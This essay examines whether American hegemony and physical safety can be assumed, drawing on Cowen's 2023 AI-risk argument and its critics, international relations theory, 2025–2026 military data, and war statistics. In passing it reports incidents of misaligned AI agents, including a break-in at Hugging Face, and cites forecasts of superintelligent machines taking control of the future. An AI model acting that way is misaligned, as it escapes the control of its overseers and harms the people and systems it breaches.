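# American dominance and physical safety as background assumptions, and how advanced AI could strain them

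## The claim that Americans have lived in unusually stable times

The United States came out of the Second World War as the strongest country in the world and has remained so. In the eight decades since, no foreign army has invaded its mainland, and the leading powers have not fought another general war like those that began in 1914 and 1939. Few people now alive in rich countries remember a great-power war (a direct war between two or more of the strongest states of the time) on that scale, and they plan their careers, pensions and investments accordingly. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence likewise describe its effects on jobs or science in a world where the United States still leads and rich countries are still safe from large-scale attack.

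Unipolarity and hegemony, two terms for the American position, are easy to confuse. Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which one state has no equal. Hegemony is one state's lasting ability to set and enforce the main rules between states. A country far stronger than all the others could choose not to set or enforce those rules, which would be unipolarity without hegemony.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, posted *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on the blog Marginal Revolution in March 2023. He named two features of the world that had lasted his whole life: "American hegemony over much of the world, and relative physical safety for Americans," and "an absence of truly radical technological change." He wrote that everybody had been living in a bubble "outside of history," except people old enough to remember the Second World War and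 those drafted into Korea or Vietnam.

### From a stable past to "take the plunge"

Cowen was sure that AI would end the long absence of radical technological change. He was less sure about American hegemony, which he wrote "might unravel soon as well, depending how Ukraine and Taiwan fare." Russia had invaded Ukraine a year earlier, and China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island that the United States arms. He expected the good from new technology to outweigh the bad considerably, but he deliberately did not extend that optimism to the loss of American hegemony.

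Cowen then argued that nobody at the start of printing, or of fossil fuels, had much idea of what would follow. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also brought the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he hinted that it contributed to Europe's wars of religion. He thought anyone replaying history would still choose to have it.

Cowen concluded from this record that the right response to forecasts of existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "radical agnosticism", on which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely." This conclusion made the essay controversial. AGI means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Some writers assign a high probability to this risk, but Cowen declined to argue with them on their own terms. He also distrusted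 how people reach such forecasts. He thought destruction was easier to describe than a working future, so people who reason from a blank slate grow gloomier the longer they go on. He still favoured work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and had funded some of it.

Cowen raised an objection to his own view when he asked whether anyone would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He still concluded that "we should take the plunge," and his answer to the objection depends on the claim about stable times. He wrote that the stasis was going to end anyway, so people could choose only between upheaval with the benefits of AI and upheaval without them. The benefits he listed included help against other existential risks and, because Americans led in AI, the promise of "extending American hegemony just a bit more". He feared that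 waiting would produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He also saw no prospect of an international agreement, since governments could not revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine.

Cowen's argument relies on medium-term predictions that the stasis would end whatever anyone did, that AI would do more good than harm, and that American hegemony would gain from building AI quickly. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, nobody can foresee those things either. The end of one kind of stability also doesn't oblige anyone to hurry the end of another. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for example, would be a disaster for American influence in Asia, but it wouldn't settle how fast to build AI.

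### The replies

In the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander criticized the reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He gave the example of an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, which nobody would assume was harmless just because they couldn't predict what it would do.

Alexander then looked for a better version of Cowen's argument and tried three.

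- Perhaps Cowen meant that things rarely kill all of humanity, so that the estimate should stay low without strong evidence. But the base rate depends on the comparison. A hundred or so major inventions have killed nobody off, while each more intelligent successor in the human line, on Alexander's telling, wiped out its predecessor.
- Perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is one scenario among a hundred and so deserves about one per cent. That works only if the scenarios are equally likely and equally specific, and a clever person could shrink any danger by inventing more harmless alternatives.
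- Perhaps an unproven danger counts as zero. Alexander answered with early 2020, when doctors had no study showing that the new coronavirus passed between people and told the public to relax.

Alexander estimated the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent. He wrote that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 per cent chance, and that any other number needs a specific argument. His own complaint about counting scenarios applies to this rule too, because the answer depends on how one divides up the question. His main point still holds, which is that "distant possibility" is also an estimate and Cowen had given no grounds for it. But Alexander skipped the middle of the essay, where Cowen claimed that the stasis was ending regardless, and this omission makes Cowen's conclusion look sillier than it was.

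Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, addressed that step in a line-by-line response. He agreed that AI progress would continue and that nobody could keep things as they were. But he didn't think this meant people should board the uncertain plane now. He argued that if everyone must fly eventually, people should work on aircraft safety first. He also thought that calling the race with China unavoidable would make it faster and more dangerous. He held that broad forecasts are possible where detailed ones fail. For example, someone watching early humans master fire could have guessed that they would come to dominate other animals. Similarly, Mowshowitz expected that machines smarter and faster than people would by default take control of the future, and that most such futures would be bad for humans. He mainly feared superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at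 nearly all intellectual tasks, and was content with the AI of 2023.

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner rejected both "shut it all down" and "just go for it". He compared them to the two loud camps of the pandemic, which wanted permanent lockdown or no precautions at all, and called for an alignment programme modelled on the American crash effort to make Covid vaccines. He also said AGI would be the most powerful weapon people had ever made. If that is right, AI directly affects American hegemony and physical safety, and Cowen's two features of the landscape cannot be handled separately.

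### What has changed since 2023

Cowen's forecast about technology has held up well. As of December 2026, the leading AI models work as agents, alone or in large groups, using computers and other software to pursue a given goal with little supervision. They often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the companies that develop them. American companies make the strongest public models, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Human control of these agents is less impressive. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, begins from a series of incidents with misaligned agents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

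Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, doubted that there is a line at which AI becomes AGI. He sees a continuum of more and more powerful systems, and he expects their effects to arrive slowly. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, pointed out that government and other inefficient sectors make up a large and growing part of the economy and will be slow to use AI well. In February 2026 he told Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer, who had run national security policy in the Biden White House, that AI would not make the world very different within five years but would within ten to fifteen (Sullivan and Finer, 2026, *AI With a Western Soul*).

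His position on uncertainty has shifted. Soon after the first replies, in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he put the burden of proof on people worried about AI and argued that they needed a more convincing case. By September 2026, according to Matthew Yglesias in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026), he was challenging them to make predictions that people could invest on. Yglesias replied that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, along the lines of "buy Nvidia", the chipmaker. Markets are a poor test of these worries, because someone who expects a catastrophe can also expect AI companies to grow rich until it happens, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

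In the July talk, Cowen made a point his critics could have made: "If you're agnostic, you ought to be worried." He was speaking about the decline of a whole class of well-paid professionals and the politics that might follow, and he still thought powerful AI more likely to be good than bad. But his reasoning applies more broadly. Things are going fairly well now and can always get worse, so not knowing is a reason for concern. In 2023 he had used agnosticism to play down concern.

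His hopes for American hegemony have stayed modest. He told Sullivan and Finer that a big AI lead over China would be like the few years when only the United States had the atom bomb. It might make Taiwan safe for two or three years, but then China would catch up and both sides would be in the same position as before, with more destructive weapons. Parrack puts the present American lead at a few months in research and about nine times China's compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI.

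Cowen had dismissed the question of slowing AI down, but it is open again. In September 2026 the heads of rival AI companies called for restraint. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Governments had moved less toward restraint. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), described "two barely controlled AI races", one among companies and one between superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement. Cowen has not changed his mind about slowing down. In March he argued in The Free Press that America's enemies would not do it, and in August he answered the question of what could stop or greatly slow AI with "Not much" in the same publication. But his view of China has softened, and he now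 expects Washington and Beijing to cooperate at times against smaller troublemakers, much as the Americans and Soviets did against Germany.

### Three claims inside one assumption

Plans and forecasts that take American dominance and physical safety for granted tend to conflate three claims: that the period was stable, that American power made it stable, and that the stability will last. Cowen asserted the first, suggested the second by listing hegemony and safety as a single feature, and doubted the third. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Records of wars and deaths help show whether the period was stable. Crediting American power requires estimating what would have happened without it and considering other possible causes, such as nuclear weapons and trade. The third claim is a forecast, and it can be wrong even if the first two are right. If American power kept the peace and is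 now fading, the long peace so far is no reason to expect peace to continue.

Mowshowitz disputed the first claim in part. He had grown up with rotary telephones and no internet, so he did not see his lifetime as technologically stable, and in March 2020 he saw daily life change faster than at almost any time in history. These are fair points that narrow the claim. The post-war decades look stable in terms of war and conquest, but much less so in terms of pandemics or daily life.

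He agreed that life had been physically very safe, but gave American hegemony almost none of the credit. He credited other advances and a caution he considers excessive, and observed that life is just as safe in many places outside the United States. He is probably right about disease, accidents and crime, but war is different because many of those other safe places are American allies. Extended deterrence is a promise to defend an ally, made so that potential attackers expect an attack to fail or to do them too much harm. If such promises work, which scholars dispute, then Tokyo and Warsaw are safe partly because of American power, and their safety isn't evidence that American power is irrelevant.

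The United States could also lose much of its hegemony in the future while Americans at home stay as safe as before, at least for a time. Cowen told Sullivan and Finer that he would bet against a great-power war because he guessed that the United States would not fight for Taiwan. He was far less confident that it would avoid being pushed out of most of Asia, which he called "a much worse world than what we have right now." Change can also come from Washington. In the same month, after an operation against a Mexican drug lord in which the United States seemed to have helped, Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that American foreign policy was "returning to much earlier eras in a number of regards."

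Policymakers can rely on stability without saying so. George W. Bush's administration set out to reduce the country's commitments around the world. That policy was sensible as long as dangers abroad stayed abroad, a condition so familiar in early 2001 that nobody needed to state it. The attacks of September 11 ended that condition, and the administration was soon fighting in Afghanistan and then in Iraq. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, list this reversal with two others. Revolutions across the Arab world drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East as he was trying to leave, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope that "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow would free him to concentrate on China. They argue that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms they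 might take. They expect AI to bring even greater disruption, and they want officials to prepare for it now, whether or not those officials believe the optimistic forecasts about the technology.

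## How American power is supposed to keep the peace

The presidents whose plans broke down in the Middle East and Ukraine had counted on trouble abroad staying small. According to hegemonic stability theory, it might stay small because the world is more orderly when one state dominates and is willing to bear the burden of keeping order. Economists first used the idea to explain financial crises, and political scientists later extended it to war.

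American power could produce peace in several ways. A very large lead could discourage anyone from challenging the United States. Its alliances could deter attacks and remove allies' need to arm themselves. It could also provide services, such as safe shipping routes and emergency loans, that give other governments a reason to support the existing order. Any of these could fail without the others, as when the United States keeps its lead but abandons its allies, or defends them but wrecks the trading system.

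### A lead too large to challenge

*The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth 1999) argued that American dominance was durable and peaceful. Great powers had often fought over who would lead. After the Soviet Union collapsed, no state could expect to beat the United States in a war or a long rivalry, so none had much reason to begin one. Quarrels between lesser powers would also ease, because everyone knew that the side Washington backed would win. Most governments would find it easier to side with the Americans than to oppose them.

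This argument requires the United States to have a huge lead and to stay involved, and Wohlforth thought American withdrawal was the main danger. He also accepted that it was weaker for a conflict between a second-rank power and a smaller country without close ties to Washington, which roughly describes Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), expected American dominance itself to provoke resistance. He thought dominant states exhaust themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad. Even a restrained one worries other states, which can't know how it will behave later, so they build up their own forces or form alliances against it. This response is called balancing, and Waltz's examples included the coalitions against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. He admitted that his theory could not predict when balancing would happen.

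That admission makes the theory hard to test. In the early 1990s Waltz and Christopher Layne both predicted that new great powers would soon appear, and in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) Layne wrote that "these predictions were wrong." He explained that the likely challengers had troubles at home and felt pressure to align with Washington as well as to resist it. Balancing against a state that already dominates is also harder than balancing against one still rising. China's growth since then makes the prediction look better, but it is weaker evidence for the mechanism behind it, because poor countries that adopt existing technology often grow fast whatever the balance of power. Waltz himself expected China to become a great power "even without trying very hard."

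Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), asked whether a world with one great power had been peaceful. He counted one "great-power year" for each great power in each calendar year, then worked out how often that power was fighting a war between states. From 1816 to 1945, when there were several great powers, they were at war in 143 of 791 great-power years, or 18 per cent. In the Cold War the figure was 14 of 88, or 16 per cent. From 1990 to 2011, when the United States was the only great power, it was at war in 13 of 22 years, or 59 per cent.

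Part of that jump comes from the method. The Cold War figure averages the United States with the Soviet Union, which fought hardly any wars of the kind Monteiro counted. Korea and Vietnam account for about 13 of the 14 years, so the American share alone still about doubled, from roughly 30 per cent to 59 per cent. The measure also gives a year of the First World War the same weight as a year in Afghanistan, so it shows how often great powers fought, not how many people died.

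Monteiro attributed the pattern to the lack of a second superpower. During the Cold War, a small state that quarrelled with one superpower could seek protection from the other. With only one superpower, a government that distrusts Washington has no such protector and may try to build its own deterrent, which gives Washington a reason to attack before the deterrent is ready. The American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026 looks much like this. Monteiro didn't think American withdrawal would solve the problem, because he expected it to allow wars among the other major powers. His later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), argued that the United States could keep its military lead for a long time if it stayed engaged and accommodated China's economic growth, but that it would have to fight often.

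Newer data support Monteiro on American behaviour. In *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025) compared 1945–1990 with the years after 1990, using a record of American interventions that includes threats and shows of force as well as wars. Interventions became significantly more frequent after 1990 in statistical models that allowed for the tendency of one intervention to lead to another. They note that this need not make the world as a whole more violent. Wohlforth could be right about rivalry among the strongest states and Monteiro about wars against weak ones.

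### Alliances that deter and restrain

For extended deterrence to work, the United States has to convince the ally, as well as the potential attacker, that it would defend the ally. An ally that doubts this may build a large force of its own. American bases and nuclear weapons are meant to convince both. If they do, they may also prevent arms races between allies. Waltz quoted a European diplomat on why a distant protector was acceptable: "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own."

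The promise is weakest where keeping it would put American cities at risk. Waltz noted that western Europeans began to doubt the American nuclear guarantee in the 1950s, as Soviet strength grew, and that the Japanese had similar doubts from the 1970s. Yet these allies kept their forces modest for decades. According to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, Germany's military spending in 2025 exceeded 2 per cent of national output for the first time since 1990, and Japan's reached 1.4 per cent, its highest share since 1958.

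Low military spending doesn't prove that the American promise of protection worked, because countries that see no threat also spend little. *The Security Benefits of Hegemony*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, warned against judging the promise's effect by world totals, because East Asia, where the United States protects several countries, should respond differently from sub-Saharan Africa, where it makes no such promises.

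Russia attacked Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. Neither country belonged to NATO, the alliance of the United States, Canada and thirty European countries. Russia has not invaded Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004 and are much smaller than Ukraine. This contrast is probably the best evidence that alliances deter attacks, but it isn't conclusive. Russia may want Ukraine more than it wants the Baltic states, and NATO may have admitted the countries whose membership Russia was least prepared to fight over.

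### Sea lanes, loans and institutions

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger concluded that the Depression of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain had become too weak to stabilize the world economy and the United States was unwilling to, as his former student Brad DeLong recounts in *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*. Nobody kept markets open or lent to countries during financial panics, so each government protected itself at the others' expense.

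Open sea lanes and a stable financial system are public goods, which benefit all countries whether or not they help pay for them. Each small country is therefore tempted to let others pay. A very large country may gain enough to provide these goods alone, as when the American central bank lent dollars to foreign central banks in 2008. The political scientist Robert Gilpin added that leading states that provide such goods give other states "an interest in following their lead", and so need less force.

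For these services to keep the peace, credit and trade have to prevent slumps, and fewer slumps have to lead to fewer aggressive governments. The 1930s are the standard example, but a single decade can't show how reliable each step is. The leading state can also use these services to coerce other countries, for instance by shutting an opponent out of the dollar system or putting tariffs on its friends.

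Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that the arrangements could survive even if the state that built them declined. Institutions such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) make it easier for members to bargain and to see who is keeping their promises, so members have reasons to preserve these institutions. Waltz replied that institutions last in their original form only while they serve the states that created them. He pointed to 1971, when Richard Nixon broke with the post-war monetary system because it no longer suited the United States.

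The IMF's history supports both of them. It outlived the fixed exchange rates it was created to manage and took on other tasks. But Keohane's argument applies better to loans than to defence. The IMF can lend to a country in crisis without American troops, whereas NATO would be much weaker without them.

### Other explanations of the peace

Some scholars doubt that American power had much to do with the peace. In *Unipolarity, Hegemony, and the New Peace* (2017), Fettweis found little support for the idea that American dominance caused the decline in armed conflict. He thought the two probably just happened at the same time, and he expected peace to outlast the dominance. He has pointed out that wars became less common in the 1990s, while the United States cut its military spending by about a quarter.

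The 1990s are a weaker test than they seem, because the American lead did not shrink. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russian spending had fallen much further than American spending. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money puts the American share of world military spending at around 40 per cent throughout 1993–2017. Fettweis's example shows that peace did not depend on the size of the American budget, but it can't show what would have happened without an American lead.

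The main rival explanations make different predictions.

- If nuclear weapons kept the peace, it should hold between states that could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and it should continue when American dominance ends. States without such weapons get no direct protection.
- If trade kept the peace, countries that trade heavily should fight less, and the risk should rise as the United States and China cut their economic ties.
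- If democracy did, the peace should hold mainly between democracies. That can't explain why the Americans and Soviets never went to war, and Monteiro found it puzzling that the state fighting most often after 1990 was a democracy.
- Mueller, in *“Pax Americana” Is a Myth*, credits a general aversion to international war. On this view an American withdrawal should matter little as long as the aversion lasts.

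The United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other for more than forty years while neither dominated the world, so unipolarity cannot explain that part of the peace. Nuclear weapons can explain it, and American alliances may have helped.

The causes are also hard to separate. Duck of Minerva's *Hegemony vs. Globalization* notes that long-term growth in trade goes back to about 1945, when the United States produced around half of the world's output, and that trade may have helped to keep the country dominant. American security guarantees also rely partly on nuclear weapons. To separate these causes, researchers need cases where one changes and the others stay the same. If the United States withdrew from part of Europe while arsenals and trade stayed as they were, a new attack there would be evidence against Fettweis and Mueller, while years of calm would support them.

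### American power in 2026

Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, argued that a system is unipolar only if one state leads in every important kind of capability. Their figures for 2009 are the baseline here. The recent output figures come from Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the October forecasts in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The recent military figures come from SIPRI.

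| Measure | 2009 | 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of world output, at market exchange rates | 23% | 25% |
| Chinese output as a percentage of American output | 32% | 66% |
| American share of world military spending | 43% | 33% |
| American military spending as a multiple of China's | 6.7 | 2.8 |

The American economy has held its share of the world's output. China's share has grown mostly at the expense of countries other than the United States, and its economy is now two thirds the size of America's. By most estimates the Soviet economy was never much more than half the size of the American one, yet scholars still treated the Soviet Union as a pole in world politics.

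The United States spent $954 billion on its military in 2025, against an estimated $336 billion in China. American spending fell by 7.5 per cent that year, mainly, according to SIPRI, because Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine through the Pentagon, and SIPRI counts such aid as the donor's spending. SIPRI's Nan Tian, quoted in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, expected the fall to be short-lived, since Congress had approved more than $1 trillion for 2026. Over the decade to 2025, however, Chinese spending rose by 62 per cent after inflation and American spending by only 11 per cent. China also gets more for its money because wages are lower there, and it can concentrate on its own region while American forces are spread around the world.

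China already leads at sea by some measures. It had more than 370 warships and submarines, according to the Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military, while the American fleet had just under 300. American ships are larger on average, and the United States has far more aircraft carriers. But American naval intelligence estimated in 2023 that China's shipyards had more than 200 times the capacity of America's. Most of that capacity is used to build merchant ships, but in a long war it could help China repair damaged warships and replace lost ones. The United States is still ahead in submarines and is spending heavily on them, with $13.9 billion for the Virginia class and $9.9 billion for the nuclear-armed Columbia class in 2025.

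If unipolarity requires one country to lead in everything, the world is no longer clearly unipolar. Toft argues in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* that it is moving toward a system of two great powers. The United States can still be the stronger of the two.

### Why total output can mislead

China's economy was larger than Britain's in the early nineteenth century, but Britain defeated China in the Opium Wars. Most of China's output went to feeding a huge population, which left little for ships and guns. Total output includes all of that production, so it overstates the resources a government can use for war.

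In 2018 the political scientist Michael Beckley proposed multiplying a country's output by its output per head. If output is Y and population is P, the index is

Y × (Y / P) = Y² / P.

Output per head stands in for both efficiency and how much is left after people meet their basic needs. If two countries have equal output but one has four times as many people, the more populous one scores a quarter as much.

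Forecasts for 2026 put output at $32.64 trillion in the United States and $21.55 trillion in China. Their populations are about 343 million and 1.4 billion, so output per person is roughly $95,000 and $15,400. The American lead is 1.5 to 1 in total output and about 9 to 1 on Beckley's index.

Those figures use market exchange rates, which understate what Chinese money buys in China. Purchasing power parity corrects for differences in prices. With that correction, Statistics Times (2026) puts China's output $11.7 trillion above that of the United States, using IMF projections from October 2025. Adding that gap to the American total gives China about $44 trillion, so American output is about 0.74 times China's. With these adjusted figures, the United States still leads by about 2.2 to 1 on Beckley's index.

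| American power relative to China's | Total output | Beckley's index |
|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | 1.5 | about 9 |
| Purchasing power parity | 0.74 | about 2.2 |

Market exchange rates are better for valuing things a country must buy abroad, such as oil and advanced machinery, while purchasing power is better for soldiers' pay and ships built at home. A realistic figure for military power lies at some unknown point between the two.

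Beckley's index has its own flaw, which is that it divides by population, so adding a person who produces less than half the national average lowers the score. A country could therefore raise its score by giving away a poor region, even if that region supplied soldiers and factory workers. The index is probably a better guide to which country can develop advanced weapons and fight far from home than to how a long war near China's coast would go, where the number of ships and missiles each side can build would matter a great deal.

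Neither measure includes allies. NATO members spent $1,581 billion on their militaries in 2025, including $559 billion by the European members. Together with Japan, South Korea and Australia, they account for about 60 per cent of world military spending, compared with 18 per cent for China and Russia combined. Without its allies, the United States spends less than twice as much as China and Russia combined. Much of the American advantage therefore depends on other governments' decisions.

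### Whether the United States is willing

Hegemony requires will as well as strength, and in the 1920s the United States was strong but unwilling to lead. Waltz thought the end of the Soviet threat might weaken American commitment again, because "absence of threat permits policy to become capricious."

The Trump administration narrowed the country's aims in the National Security Strategy it published in late 2025. SIPRI lists military dominance in the Western Hemisphere and deterring China in the Indo-Pacific among the strategy's key goals. The administration also rejected the idea that Americans should hold up the entire world order and told rich allies to take the main responsibility for their own regions.

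Disputes within NATO concern both money and trust. In June 2025 its members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of output by 2035. Spain refused to commit to that figure, though its military spending rose by 50 per cent that year, to 2.1 per cent of output. By SIPRI's count, 23 of the 32 members spent at least 2 per cent of output on their militaries in 2025. Disputes over money are easier to settle, since governments can compromise on a percentage. Trump has sought control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member, and in January 2025 he declined to rule out using force to get it. Such threats directly weaken extended deterrence, because an ally can't rely fully on a protector that may want its territory.

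The war with Iran tested both American will and capacity. The United States and Israel attacked in late February 2026, as Common Dreams reported, and by July there were ceasefires and a memorandum of understanding between Washington and Tehran. The war showed that the United States had not withdrawn from the world. But being willing to attack an enemy is different from being willing to defend an ally, so the war gave little evidence of what the United States would do for Estonia or Taiwan.

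It did draw on forces that deterrence elsewhere depends on. A carrier or an air-defence battery sent to the Gulf can't also be in the western Pacific. Ships and batteries can return, but fired missiles have to be replaced. In the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, American forces fired more than a hundred interceptors from THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles. Press estimates put this at about a quarter of the American stock, and factories were making a few dozen a year at most. The 2026 war began eight months later, before factories could have replaced them. A country with the world's largest military budget can therefore still be short of the particular weapons it needs for a second war.

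The war also complicates the claim that American power provides public goods. The United States is supposed to keep energy flowing, but it helped to start the war, which disrupted supplies. In its *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), published in July, the IMF said energy prices were still about 25 per cent above their pre-war level, although they had fallen from their April peak. Still, oil futures pointed to an average price of $78 a barrel for the year, well below the $100 in the IMF's adverse scenario, so the world economy absorbed the shock better than the IMF had feared.

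### Decline or adjustment

DeLong thinks American hegemony is over. He argues that allies no longer trust Washington to keep its word, that attacks on science and immigration will weaken the economy, and that a future president could not simply restore the position of 2016. He expects a balance of power rather than Chinese hegemony, because China's leaders show little interest in taking on the burden. His point about trust is strong, since a guarantee is worth little if nobody believes it. But he exaggerates the fall by dating full American hegemony from 1945 to 2020. For more than half of that time, the Soviet Union dominated eastern Europe, and the United States could not set the rules there.

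In *Understanding change in times of crises* (2026), He, Wivel and colleagues also consider relative American decline inevitable and think Trump's policies may speed it up, but they are more hopeful about the result. They expect nuclear deterrence and weapons that favour defenders to keep the United States and China from a major war, though they don't rule out a large regional war, possibly over Taiwan.

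A more favourable reading is that Washington is adjusting to a stronger China. Its rich allies can pay more, so it makes sense to concentrate American forces in Asia and leave more of Europe's defence to Europeans. Allied budgets fit this account. European military spending rose by 14 per cent in 2025, and Germany's rose by 24 per cent. After Trump urged Taiwan to spend 10 per cent of its output on defence, it set a goal of 5 per cent by 2030. If these forces work with American ones, the alliances could become stronger even as the American share of spending falls.

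The same budgets could also reflect decline, because governments that have stopped trusting Washington would rearm too. Layne used "leash-slipping" to describe allies who build up their forces to gain independence from the United States, even though they don't fear an American attack. What the allies buy will be better evidence of which explanation is right than how much they spend. European forces that rely on American satellites and commanders would point to adjustment, while a separate European command with its own nuclear force would suggest that the allies were preparing to manage without the United States.

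## What eighty years without a world war can prove

The peace that scholars credit to American power, nuclear weapons or trade protected some people far better than others. Americans at home were among the safest from foreign attack. A Japanese balloon bomb killed six people in Oregon in 1945, the only deaths from enemy action on the American mainland in the Second World War. The worst foreign attack since then, on September 11, 2001, killed 2,977 people, in a year when about 16,000 others were murdered in the United States.

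American dominance may have kept foreign armies away, but it did little to prevent the violence Americans were most likely to face. Homicide has killed more than a million Americans since 1945, roughly ten times as many as died serving in Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The murder rate doubled between the early 1960s and 1980, while the country was a superpower, and had fallen back to about 5 per 100,000 people by 2024.

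People in poorer countries had a very different eighty years. *Monitoring Trends in Global Combat* (Lacina and Gleditsch, 2005) estimates about 1.25 million battle deaths in Korea and 2.1 million in Vietnam. Great powers fought in both wars, but most of the dead were Koreans, Chinese and Vietnamese. About 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam, fewer than 3 for every 100 battle deaths. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, who popularized the phrase "long peace" in 1986, meant only that the superpowers had avoided war with each other. He described the same decades as full of "protracted and devastating limited wars."

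### A record number of conflicts

The latest release of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, *UCDP* (2026), counts 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one government, the most in any year since its records begin in 1946. Thirteen of these, the most since 1992, were wars, meaning conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year. Eight of the 65 were between states, up from two in 2023. Organized violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed 94,700 of them, or 62 per cent of the world's battle deaths. Another 76,500 people died in deliberate attacks on civilians, above all in Sudan.

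The count includes small conflicts, because the threshold is 25 battle deaths in a year. PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, lists border clashes between Thailand and Cambodia among the interstate conflicts of 2025, along with confrontations involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States. None of the year's eight interstate conflicts was between two of the strongest states, though India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, also fought.

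The world had more conflicts in 2025 than in any year since 1946, but a randomly chosen person was much less likely to die in one than in the early 1950s. Battle deaths in 2025 were about 1.9 per 100,000 people worldwide, while the Korean War alone killed roughly 16 per 100,000 in each year that it lasted. Even counting the civilians killed in Sudan and elsewhere, organized violence killed about 3 per 100,000 in 2025, fewer than the 5 to 6 killed by homicide in a typical recent year.

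### Why the averages mislead

Trends in war are hard to detect because a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. The Correlates of War dataset, which most researchers use, lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The smallest killed 1,000 soldiers and the largest, the Second World War, killed 16.6 million. A distribution like this has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but still likely enough to matter, and a single one can exceed all the others combined.

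Human height has no such tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines Americans with their real average height of 1.7 metres, but with heights that follow the heavy-tailed pattern of war sizes. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring them in random order would find long runs of tiny people, and might wrongly conclude that Americans were shrinking before reaching the giant.

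Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, fitted a power law to wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. He estimated that the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−1.53), which makes the share of wars with more than x deaths proportional to x^(−0.53). When the size threshold rises tenfold, the share of wars above it falls to 10^(−0.53), or about 30 per cent, of what it was. For every ten wars that pass 100,000 battle deaths, about three should pass a million. Because very large wars are this likely, the average size of past wars is a poor predictor of the size of the next one.

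### The dispute over the long peace

Steven Pinker, a psychologist, argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of nearly every kind, from murder to war between states, had declined over the long run. He knew that the distribution of war deaths has a heavy tail, and wrote that a war killing 100 million people was extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely." But his evidence on war came largely from graphs of past deaths, many of them adjusted for population. Critics asked whether an unchanging process could have produced the same graphs by chance.

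Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected data on 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people, going back to Boudicca's revolt against the Romans. Conflicts with at least five million deaths came about 93 years apart on average, so they thought sixty years without one was far too short to establish a decline. A simple calculation supports them. If such wars arrive at random, on average once every 93 years, a sixty-year stretch has about an even chance of containing none. Scaling old death tolls up to today's population cuts the average gap to 35 years, which still leaves an 18 per cent chance.

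Cirillo and Taleb also found that the average death toll in their data understates the true average, because the sample is unlikely to contain the worst war that could happen. After capping possible deaths at the world's population, they estimated that the true average for large conflicts is about twice the observed one. But they overstate their result when they call it "at variance" with the idea of a long peace. Their test is too weak to support more than what they say elsewhere in the paper, that the data favour neither change nor continuity.

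Clauset asked how long the peace would have to last to count as evidence of change. He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. From 1823 to 1939 there were 19, or one every 6.2 years. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the starting dates of all 95 wars but drawing each war's size at random from the whole list, as if nothing had changed in 1945. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as free of large wars as the real one.

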